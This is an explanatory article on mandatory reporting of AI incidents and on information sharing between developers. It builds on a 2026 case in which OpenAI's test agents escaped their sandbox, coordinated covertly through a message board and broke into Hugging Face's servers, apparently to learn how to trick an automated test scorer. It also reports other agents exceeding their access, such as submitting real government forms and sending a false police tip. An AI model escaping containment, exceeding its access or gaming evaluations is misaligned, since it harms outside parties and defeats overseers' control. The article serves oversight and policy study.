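# Mandatory reporting of AI vulnerabilities and failures, and the sharing of incident information among developers

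## Incidents, vulnerabilities and the path of a report

Mandatory reporting of AI vulnerabilities and failures is a legal duty on companies that develop AI systems to tell a public authority when a system fails or, in broader versions of the duty, turns out to have a dangerous weakness. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind for frontier developers, roughly the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the usual rationale: AI companies know far more than governments do about the technology and its risks, and they may be reluctant to disclose events that would narrow the gap. The subject also includes what happens to the information afterwards, because a report protects people only if someone acts on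 it.

In July 2026, software agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a public platform for AI models and datasets. The breach was serious, but OpenAI arguably had no legal obligation to report it.

### Terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke through a limit set for it. In the break-in at Hugging Face, an AI system did both.

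A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. For example, an agent (an AI model that acts through software tools, with little supervision) might find a working password for an outside company's server during a test, and an engineer might happen to end the test before the agent tries it.

A vulnerability is a weakness in a model, its safeguards or its surrounding software that could lead to an incident. For example, a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse, is a vulnerability even if nobody has misused it yet.

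A control incident occurs when an AI agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight imposed on it. On 26 June 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to an internal server that OpenAI had opened to them only for installing software.

A control incident can occur without harming anyone. If a criminal persuades a chatbot to write malware, that is an incident but not a control incident, because the model did what a person asked. Unlike incidents, which are events, a vulnerability is a condition with no obvious date. This is awkward for any law that counts a deadline from the day something happened.

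The statutes use narrower terms. The three American states require reports of a "critical safety incident", which they define identically, and the EU's category is the "serious incident". Many events that are incidents in the ordinary sense fall under neither term.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the federal term in websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers exactly the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI, so in federal documents it does not have its older meaning of an intellect beyond human abilities. Agencies may leave earlier documents unchanged, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion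 among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies still wrote "AI". A search of federal records from this period may therefore miss documents unless it includes both terms.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without open internet access, but they escaped. OpenAI (2026) attributed the breach to two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it had never planned to release. The research model caused most of the damage.

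OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note an agent left for other agents on an internal server to 12 May, and the first unauthorised internet connection to 26 May. OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work in isolation from one another, but they used the server as a message board, and on 4 July their traffic knocked it out of service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the server and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents had regained both the message board and internet access.

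On 10 July an agent collected Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

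METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best figures for the scale. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote it with a contractor for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

Hugging Face went public first, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It did not know which model had powered the agents, and it had reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried that the intruder had reached its data. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), an internal alert flagged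 unusual activity on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's later conference talk, that OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

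Accounts differ on who noticed the activity first. OpenAI's post of 21 July credited its own security team with discovering it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI knew. OpenAI replied that Reuters' reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them when asked, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The dates OpenAI later published fit both accounts, since they show that its internal alert did occur, but at least three days after Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement.

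Fuller accounts came later. Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem on 29 July, OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and OpenAI's 37-page report and the 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood both came out on 26 August. In July OpenAI had described agents trying to steal the answers to a test, but METR and Redwood later told Forlini that the agents could already produce an answer to any task, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI gave the same explanation in its August account. If a law had required a report within days of discovery, that report would probably have stated the wrong motive in good faith.

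### Reporting, sharing and response

People use "reporting" loosely for several flows of information. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is the most careful attempt to separate them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published it in May, two months before the breach.

The Forum uses "incident reporting" to mean a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. The information generally goes one way, from company to government. In information sharing, developers, researchers and governments continuously exchange findings about threats and weaknesses in anticipation of trouble. This exchange depends on trust, and its value drops quickly once participants fear that what they contribute will bring a penalty, a lawsuit or a commercial disadvantage. Incident response is the real-time work of containing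 the damage, repairing it and recovering, done mostly by the affected developer's own staff.

Hugging Face's notice to law enforcement was reporting, though apparently not under any AI law. Its engineers carried out incident response by closing the route of entry, rebuilding the compromised machines and replacing credentials. OpenAI's Black Hat talk comes closest to information sharing, but the audience had no obligation to share anything in return.

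The Forum argues for keeping the three apart because each works badly when it has to do another's job. If a remark in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will say less there. If a reporting deadline requires a developer to explain the cause before understanding it, the authority will get unreliable reports. An authority may also be able to receive reports without having the staff to act on them.

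All of that seems right, but the Forum also recommends that near misses and other early-warning events go mostly through voluntary channels. Its position matters here because its members, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, are the kind of companies that a wider duty would bind. It also runs its own voluntary channel, under an agreement that its members signed in March 2025. One can accept the distinction without accepting the recommendation. The agents' conduct in May and June was clearly an early warning, and the public did not hear about it until August.

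### The path of a report

A report can reduce risk only if eight steps are completed: detecting the event, deciding that it is reportable, reporting it, triaging the report, investigating, passing hardening information to other developers, notifying affected parties, and proving that the problem has been repaired. Only one of these steps is reporting in the Forum's narrow sense. The rest draw on sharing and response, and a failure at any step can waste the work done before it.

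Reporting an incident starts with detecting it, and OpenAI had several chances to do so. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the message board, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, Axios reports. The people in charge of the 5 July security incident did not know what the message board was or why it mattered. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A company cannot report what it has not noticed, or what one team noticed but did not pass on, so a duty to report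 does little without some expectation about monitoring.

Next, someone at the developer has to compare the event with the legal definition, often before anyone knows exactly what happened. The July hack probably did not meet California's definition. Mission Local reported that an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

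The report then goes to the receiving authority, the public body that the law names. In California that is the same emergency office, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains how developers can submit a report confidentially. The federal government learned of the July breach in a less orderly way. Hugging Face, the victim, informed law enforcement. A White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. On 23 July it was still unclear whether OpenAI itself had notified any federal agency. The FBI declined to comment to The National (2026), and neither OpenAI nor the Office of the National Cyber Director had replied to its questions.

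Triage means sorting reports by urgency and matching those that are related. In the case of the breach, by 16 July OpenAI had an internal file on agents misusing one of its servers, and Hugging Face knew of an intrusion by agents of unknown origin. Nobody outside the two companies had both pieces of information. An authority that received both might have connected them before 20 July, though this is speculation and assumes that some law would have required OpenAI to report what it had.

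An investigation establishes what happened and why. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour should determine which models were involved and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether something in its training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedy addresses the cause. METR concedes that this could take weeks or months. In the July case, OpenAI commissioned the outside investigators itself and limited their inquiry to the events of 7 to 13 July.

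Hardening information is what another developer needs to find and close the same weakness in its own systems. It is a small part of what an investigation finds, but the most widely useful. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, so OpenAI was evidently not the only company with problems to fix.

Affected parties are the people and organisations outside the developer whose systems, data or interests an incident touched. Hugging Face was the obvious one, and OpenAI notified it at about the time it went public. The agents had also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI was still finding such cases on 28 July, when it promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly. It also told the maker of the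 server software about the flaws its agents had found. A developer therefore cannot leave notification until the end of the path. Hugging Face needed to know at once whose agents had been inside its systems, while some of the other parties came to light only through the investigation.

The last step is proof of repair, meaning evidence that the weakness is gone, preferably checked by someone other than the developer. In early July, OpenAI believed it had dealt with the problem. It had blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and the agents were back on the internet by the day the rebuild was finished. Since then it has announced stricter isolation of its test environments, continuous testing of those barriers against simulated attacks, and a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes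 that the alert is false. The measures are sensible, but the evidence for them so far is OpenAI's own description.

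## The case for and against a legal duty to report

Nearly everything the public knows about the July breach comes from companies that chose to publish it, or from investigators whom OpenAI invited in. Supporters of a legal duty to report want to remove that choice, at least for serious events. Few opponents object to compulsory reporting of disasters. The two sides disagree mainly about which events short of a disaster the duty should cover, and how companies would behave under it.

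### Arguments for a duty

Governments know less about frontier models than the companies that train them, and the gap may be growing. Arnold and Llerena point out that developers are likely to be the first heavy users of their own models, and the models they run internally are often more capable than anything on sale and may have fewer safeguards. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one of these internal models. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast AI with older industries such as aviation, where regulators may inspect new aircraft technology, and finance, where they have privileged access to new products. AI regulators have often had to catch up with the technology. For example, early drafts of the EU AI Act did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

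A government may hold records of an AI failure without recognizing them as such. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had been filling in a practice copy of a United States government form, and when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, puts the total at 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and it apparently learned what they were only when Anthropic reported the episode, weeks or months after they arrived.

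A voluntary system also puts candid companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena warn that these companies attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company did not detect this until late September, and the police heard about it in early October and criticised the delay. A competitor that had never checked its logs would have escaped that criticism.

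CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes what looks like another example, the lawsuit that California's attorney general brought against OpenAI in November. It is weaker evidence because the suit concerns the attacks themselves and Hugging Face had already made the main one public. Still, if every frontier developer had to report, reporting would probably reflect less badly on any one company.

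Legislators need evidence too. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, is partly intended to ease this dilemma by generating evidence. Hoefer argues that collected reports could show which safeguards fail repeatedly and which alarming events almost never lead to harm. Insurers and standards bodies could also use this information.

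According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Incidents with an outside victim, and those at companies willing to disclose them, are probably overrepresented as a result. A legal duty to report would produce a more representative sample, but only of the events that its definition covers.

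### Why a company may stay silent when others would gain

Another economic argument for a duty to report is that much of a report's value, especially that of its hardening information, goes to people other than the company that makes it. If reporting has a benefit v and a cost c for the company, and a benefit w for everyone else, the company will report voluntarily only if v is greater than c, but society as a whole gains whenever v + w is greater than c. When c falls between v and v + w, the company will not report, even though society would be better off if it did.

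Suppose, using invented figures, that six developers test their agents in similar sandboxes, and one of them discovers how its agents got out. Reporting this would bring the company v = $1 million in advice and goodwill, and would cost it c = $3 million in legal fees, engineers' time and bad publicity. Each of the other five would save $2 million by closing the same hole before their own agents found it, so w = $10 million. The company keeps quiet because reporting would leave it $2 million worse off. But reporting would have left the six developers together $8 million better off (1 + 10 − 3).

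Now suppose each of the six companies makes such a discovery. If they all report, each receives warnings worth $10 million from the others and ends up $8 million ahead. But a company that kept quiet while the other five reported would be $10 million ahead. Each company therefore has a reason to keep quiet, and if they all do, they gain nothing.

Kolt and colleagues propose a way round this without a law: a principle of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. In the example, a company that didn't report would then get nothing, and any developer would benefit from reporting as long as at least two others did, though somebody would have to go first. This is a point in favour of voluntary arrangements such as the Frontier Model Forum's. But a member can contribute its dull discoveries and hold back the embarrassing ones, and the other members may never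 know. Reciprocity also does little for outsiders such as Hugging Face, which may have nothing to share until after something has gone wrong.

A legal duty works by penalizing companies that don't report. In the example, the company would report only if the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) exceeded $2 million. But the same arithmetic counts against requiring companies to report everything. If the hole existed only in one company's sandbox, so that w was only $1 million, a compulsory report would cost $3 million and produce $2 million in benefits. The economic argument therefore supports a duty to report events that others can learn a lot from, but it doesn't establish how much others must be able to learn before the duty applies.

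### Objections and replies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, objects that overly broad definitions would bring in so many reports that officials would miss the serious ones. It also objects that vague definitions would lead each company to interpret the duty differently, making the results impossible to compare. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine American industries and think it could work for AI, but they too warn against thresholds so low that reports of doubtful value swamp the system. Near misses make the problem worse, since one health care estimate puts them at up to 300 for every harmful event.

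Arnold and Llerena reply that a very high threshold is useless, because if companities need to report only mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, the authority will learn only what is already in the news. They would require less demanding reports if the duty covers many kinds of event, and more demanding ones if it covers only a few. They would also let regulators revise the list of reportable events, so that companies could stop reporting a type of event once officials understood it well.

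A reporting duty can be broad without being vague. A rule covering any unauthorised connection from a test environment to the open internet would be broad, but a company would have little trouble telling whether it applied. The Forum's demand for precision is therefore compatible with a broad duty. Supporters of such a duty also have reason to want precision, because Wei and Heim found that companies use vague requirements to avoid complying.

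Few companies would have to report in any case. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. But each developer may run thousands of agents, so the number of reports depends heavily on what counts as one event. The roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board could count as one event or 1,200. All this is a good argument for careful drafting and for an authority with enough staff to sort the reports, but a weaker argument for leaving out near misses altogether.

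A more troubling objection is that companies may look less hard for problems if they have to report what they find. Kolt and colleagues, three of whom did the work at Google DeepMind, write that a legal obligation to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Arnold and Llerena concede that if the duty begins with a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company does better to skip the assessment or do it badly. In the illustration, a developer that never found out how its agents had escaped would owe no report and would avoid the $3 million cost of reporting.

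The usual answer is to require developers to look for problems as well as report them. Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements and regular reports that do not depend on a single test before a model's release. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that no company is worse off for having searched thoroughly. GovAI would specify the data developers must preserve, making it harder to avoid the duty by keeping poor logs. Kolt and colleagues would add safe harbours for those who report and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

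These measures would help, but a regulator can check that a test took place much more easily than it can check that anybody tried hard. In some incidents the affected party may notice first, as Hugging Face did, so a developer that avoids looking risks being found out. But there is usually no outsider to notice an event that stays inside the company or a vulnerability that nobody has exploited. A wider duty would extend to such cases, and the objection still largely applies to them.

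The Forum's other main worry is that developers will stop sharing information voluntarily if reporting is compulsory. Hoefer describes the same tension from outside the industry. A candid report may set out exactly what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Wei and Heim see a conflict between learning from incidents and holding companies accountable for them. These purposes often require opposite designs, and few reporting systems achieve both, so Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems.

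Part of the worry goes away if the duty depends on the event and not on whether the company has discussed it. A company that stayed quiet in the Forum would still owe the authority a report. Silence would help it only if it had wrongly decided not to report the event, and the law has little reason to protect that kind of secrecy. The fear of lawsuits is harder to remove by drafting alone. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours for candid early reports.

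It is also unclear how much sharing there is to lose. The Forum's agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at offensive hacking. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it does not say what those improvements were. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an outside assessment, found the details of how companies implement and use the agreement unclear. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would adopt voluntary reporting as airlines and pilots have, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Outsiders have little evidence with which to judge whether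 the objection is right.

A reporting deadline set too early could also distract a company from containing the damage during an emergency, and the Forum warns that it produces unreliable reports. The July breach gives this warning some support, since OpenAI's first explanation of its agents' motives was wrong.

The best reply is to require less information at first. Arnold and Llerena would require only a simple notice when a rapid report would interfere with the response to an incident, and a thorough report once the incident is over. Wei and Heim describe a similar phased approach and note that the EU AI Act already permits it. US federal agencies must give notice of cyber incidents within an hour but can leave the analysis of causes to the end, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024).

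A short reporting deadline need not be a great burden. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July and told the public the next day. According to CalMatters, a panel convened by California's governor recommended in November that the state cut its deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The shorter deadline would not have required OpenAI to act any faster than it did.

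The Forum and its critics hold similar views on how quickly developers should report incidents, and some of the disagreement is among people who favour reporting. Arnold and Llerena think many events, including ones like the July breach, could wait longer than the few that need an immediate response from law enforcement. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force formed in October, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The right speed depends on the purpose of the report. Hugging Face needed to know within hours whose agents were in its systems, whereas a legislature can wait weeks.

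The last common objection is cost, since a single event could lead to five reports. The Paypers notes that from January 2027, large developers will face a 15-day reporting deadline in California and a 72-hour deadline in New York, and Illinois's law adds independent audits. The EU has its own duty. The Super Intelligence Force has also asked a senior defence official, Emil Michael, to design a process for notifying the federal government.

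Anthropic accepts a legal duty to report but evidently wants fewer sets of rules. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company has shown members of Congress a draft bill that would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce and would override some state laws on incident reporting.

Supporters of reporting also dislike overlapping rules. Dixon and Frase note that American states adopted a national list of serious medical events in different ways, which made national figures hard to compile. They expect the same problem with AI if each state or industry sets its own rules.

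But duplication is a reason to merge the duties, and does not show that one duty would cost too much. A second copy of the same report adds to c and almost nothing to w. One form, filed in one place, would remove much of the waste. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a precedent, since it takes a single report and passes it to the agencies concerned. The three state laws already share a definition of a critical safety incident, so a company can decide once whether an incident qualifies and work to the shortest deadline. Neither the Forum nor Arnold and Llerena estimate what the remaining differences cost.

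A single American standard does not look close. In *United States*, Tam lists incident reporting among the requirements in several bipartisan bills, none of which has become law. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear how they will approach AI. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin says that people in Washington have told him a federal override of state AI laws is "basically off the table" before the new Congress sits. Wiblin advocates California's plans and is relaying private conversations, but the slow progress of the bills is consistent with his account. Companies will probably face overlapping rules for some time.

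### Three proposals

An early episode in the July case helps show how the main proposals differ. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. This was already a control incident, but no outside victim had come forward, and there had been no deaths or billion-dollar losses.

Under the Forum's approach, reporting would be compulsory only for events that meet a precise definition tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, so OpenAI would probably have taken an event like this to a voluntary channel. Other developers might then have heard about the escape in time to check their own sandboxes. The government might not have heard, because the Forum has so far tested its channel only among its members and is still exploring how to share information with governments.

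A voluntary scheme can include the government from the start. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group, recommends voluntary reports to federal officials to keep them informed without discouraging useful innovation. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for control incidents, which Hoefer notes include channels for developers to tell the agencies about near misses.

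Arnold and Llerena, like GovAI, would require a report of the May episode. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report loss of control and the theft of a model even if no harm follows, along with safety failures and unexpected behaviour that would change officials' understanding of the risks. GovAI would add near misses, and events during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena focus more on keeping the burden of reporting low and letting regulators adjust the rules, while GovAI is more concerned with what follows a report. It would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, and it wants someone to check that developers carry out their plans to fix the failures.

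Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, propose a hybrid reporting system with three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents. Individuals and organisations could voluntarily report other incidents under published guidelines. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have an easy way to report harm they had suffered or noticed.

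Dixon and Frase propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting because each has gaps. Voluntary reporting in health care produced few reports, apparently because organisations had little incentive to take part. A mandatory system catches only what its designers thought to include. Citizen reporting, the basis of the existing public databases of AI incidents, depends largely on volunteers and press coverage. Under their proposal, one national authority would set minimum requirements for all three channels to make the data comparable, and an independent board would investigate the most significant incidents.

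The hybrid does not settle the dispute between the Forum and its critics. All of them accept some mandatory reporting and some voluntary reporting, but they disagree about which reports should be mandatory. Dixon and Frase, writing in March 2024, left the definition of a covered incident to later research, so it is impossible to say whether their mandatory channel would have covered the May episode.

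The hybrid improves the chance of hearing from people outside the companies. One example given is Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States withdrew in 2023 after it reportedly gave advice that could harm people with eating disorders. Users of such a chatbot may notice a problem before its developer does. The public could not have seen OpenAI's agents escaping in May, but by July Hugging Face could have reported what it had found through an official channel.

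### Facts and values

Many of these disagreements are about facts. Nobody yet knows how many reports a rule on near misses would produce, whether Forum members would share less under a wider duty, or how often a notice written in the first 48 hours would be wrong. A state could answer some of these questions by adopting a wide rule for a fixed period and counting the reports it received. The effect on testing would be harder to measure, because a test that a company decides not to run may leave no record.

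Other disagreements would remain even with good data. Comparing v + w with c treats a dollar of cost to a developer as equal to a dollar of benefit to someone else. One might object that the developer chose to run the risk and the outsider did not. Counting the cost of lawsuits raises a similar problem. If a report helps an affected party win $1 million in compensation, the developer loses what that party gains. Whether that is a reason against requiring the report depends on who ought to bear the loss.

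Balancing learning against accountability also involves a choice of values. A promise not to use reports against the companies that make them might bring in more information and prevent more harm, but it could also reduce the penalty for a careless company. Even if people agreed on how many incidents the promise would prevent, some would accept the trade-off and others would find it unjust.

Arnold and Llerena regard the government's limited knowledge of the most advanced models as a problem for democratic governance as much as for safety. Someone who agrees could support a wide duty even if the reports prevented few incidents. The Forum's case is about which arrangements produce useful information, so it does not really answer this argument. Someone who highly values commercial confidentiality, or who distrusts the government with details of dangerous weaknesses, might oppose even a cheap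 and well-designed duty.

Disagreement over the reporting threshold is partly about facts and partly about values. Officials could learn from experience how many trivial reports they would have to read for each useful warning. How many they should be willing to read depends on how much worse it is to miss a warning than to waste time on a trivial report.

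## What compulsory reporting has achieved in other industries

Officials in several older industries have decades of experience with incident reporting. Wei and Heim compared nine in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They did not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis, and little of the evidence they collected measures whether a legal duty to report reduced harm. The best evidence that such a duty can reduce harm comes from data breach laws. Aviation and road safety offer more evidence about why some reporting systems receive useful reports and others don't.

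### Aviation

American aviation has both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents but cannot regulate anyone. It lets outside experts and the parties involved take part, and access to information about the incident gives companies a reason to cooperate.

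A pilot who nearly causes an accident has a reason to keep quiet about it. The FAA addresses this through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1975. The pilot sends a report to NASA, which runs the system for the FAA and has no power over airlines. NASA removes the details that identify the pilot. With certain exceptions, the FAA may not use the report in an enforcement action, though it may still learn of the event from somebody else.

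By 2023 the Aviation Safety Reporting System had received more than two million reports, an average of over 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim say it has regularly warned of hazards and provided information that no other source had. Neither the number of reports nor their assessment shows how many accidents the system has prevented.

Aviation researchers can also estimate how much the authorities miss. One study estimated that 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife were reported to the FAA. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff added details about some collisions that others had already reported. Nobody can make a similar estimate for AI incidents, because nobody outside the developers knows roughly how many occur.

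An AI version of the ASRS might not attract enough participants. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar confidential system for trains, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted recipient and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to secure wide participation. The FAA had also involved the aviation industry in designing the ASRS from an early stage, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in AI.

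Another difference is that the ASRS protects individuals from their regulator, while the AI laws put the duty to report on companies. Companies may worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity than about the regulator, and a safe harbour copied from aviation would do little to ease those worries.

### Medicine

Medicine relies more on compulsion. Hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and manufacturers of medical devices must report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to one analysis that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers' compulsory reports make up 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central database. The FDA would probably receive far fewer reports if manufacturers had no duty to submit them. But the number of reports can't show how many cases manufacturers missed or left out.

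Other evidence suggests that any one group of reporters will miss some incidents. In a study of an emergency department, staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also identified some. Fear of legal consequences also stops some people from reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. The actual effect of such protection could be smaller, since physicians may not do what they said they would.

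Medicine also provides the best-known figures on near misses. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. That is four to five near misses for every harmful event, or more than 80 for every event that caused major harm. The much higher estimate of up to 300 also comes from health care. The ratio depends on what counts as harm and on which near misses people notice and report.

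These differences greatly affect how large the receiving authority needs to be. If AI developers had ten harmful incidents a year, a ratio of four or five would add 40 to 50 near misses, which one official could read carefully, while a ratio of 300 would add 3,000. There is no good reason to expect AI to match either medical figure.

Medical reports also concern fairly stable products. A tablet normally has the same active ingredient from one year to the next, and prescription records show roughly how many people take it. An AI developer may change a model or its safeguards every few weeks, and may run it internally without the safeguards that customers get, as OpenAI did in the July tests. A report about one version may not apply to the next. Wei and Heim add that AI safety failures are probabilistic, so a developer may be unable to remove one as cleanly as it would patch a software flaw.

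### Data breaches

Many American states require companies to report data breaches, and some require them to report breaches to the state's attorney general. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim describe, found that compulsory reporting to attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average.

Wei and Heim suggest that the duty to report may have deterred companies from unsafe practices. If so, the laws worked even if no other company learned anything from the reports. Most proposals for AI emphasise shared lessons rather than deterrence. Deterrence depends on companies expecting reporting to have unpleasant consequences, so legal protections that encourage candour could weaken it.

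The study measured complaints, which are only a rough guide to the number of thefts. But the complaints came from consumers, so a company could not improve the result simply by reporting fewer breaches. They are therefore better evidence than a count of companies' breach reports.

Kesari also found that the wording of the laws mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. AI developers will probably read the definitions in AI reporting rules just as literally.

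This research would be very hard to repeat for frontier AI. Identity theft is common enough that a 10% change is visible in the figures. Suppose a law cut serious AI incidents from 20 a year to 18. If the incidents were independent of one another, chance alone would typically move the yearly count by four or five. Distinguishing the drop from chance at the usual level of confidence would take nearly 40 years of records before the law and as many after it. Researchers would also lack a good comparison group, because a developer that changes its practices to comply with California law will probably change them everywhere. Even if legislators delay acting on AI, they will probably never get evidence as strong as the evidence on identity theft.

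### Automated driving

The closest precedent for the AI laws covers one kind of AI, the systems that drive cars. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, ordered a list of manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), relies on a power NHTSA already had, so Congress did not have to pass a new law.

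The order covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving within set conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver's full attention. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company must report a crash within five days if the system was running in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed, and many less serious crashes go into monthly reports.

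NHTSA wrote a broad and objective definition of a crash so that companies would have few judgements to make. Wei and Heim report that when earlier, vague rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave misleading answers. One manufacturer later issued a recall for the problem NHTSA had identified.

The five days start when the company receives notice of a crash. An allegation in a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company hasn't verified it. Even so, NHTSA estimates from its experience so far that companies will need to update only 9% of the five-day reports on driver assistance and 4% of those on automated driving.

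These figures are encouraging for supporters of short deadlines, but they have two weaknesses. Companies must report new information they receive but don't have to look for it, so an error may stay in the record. The form also mostly covers what happened in the crash, which is easier to establish than why a system behaved as it did. OpenAI at first got the why wrong in July.

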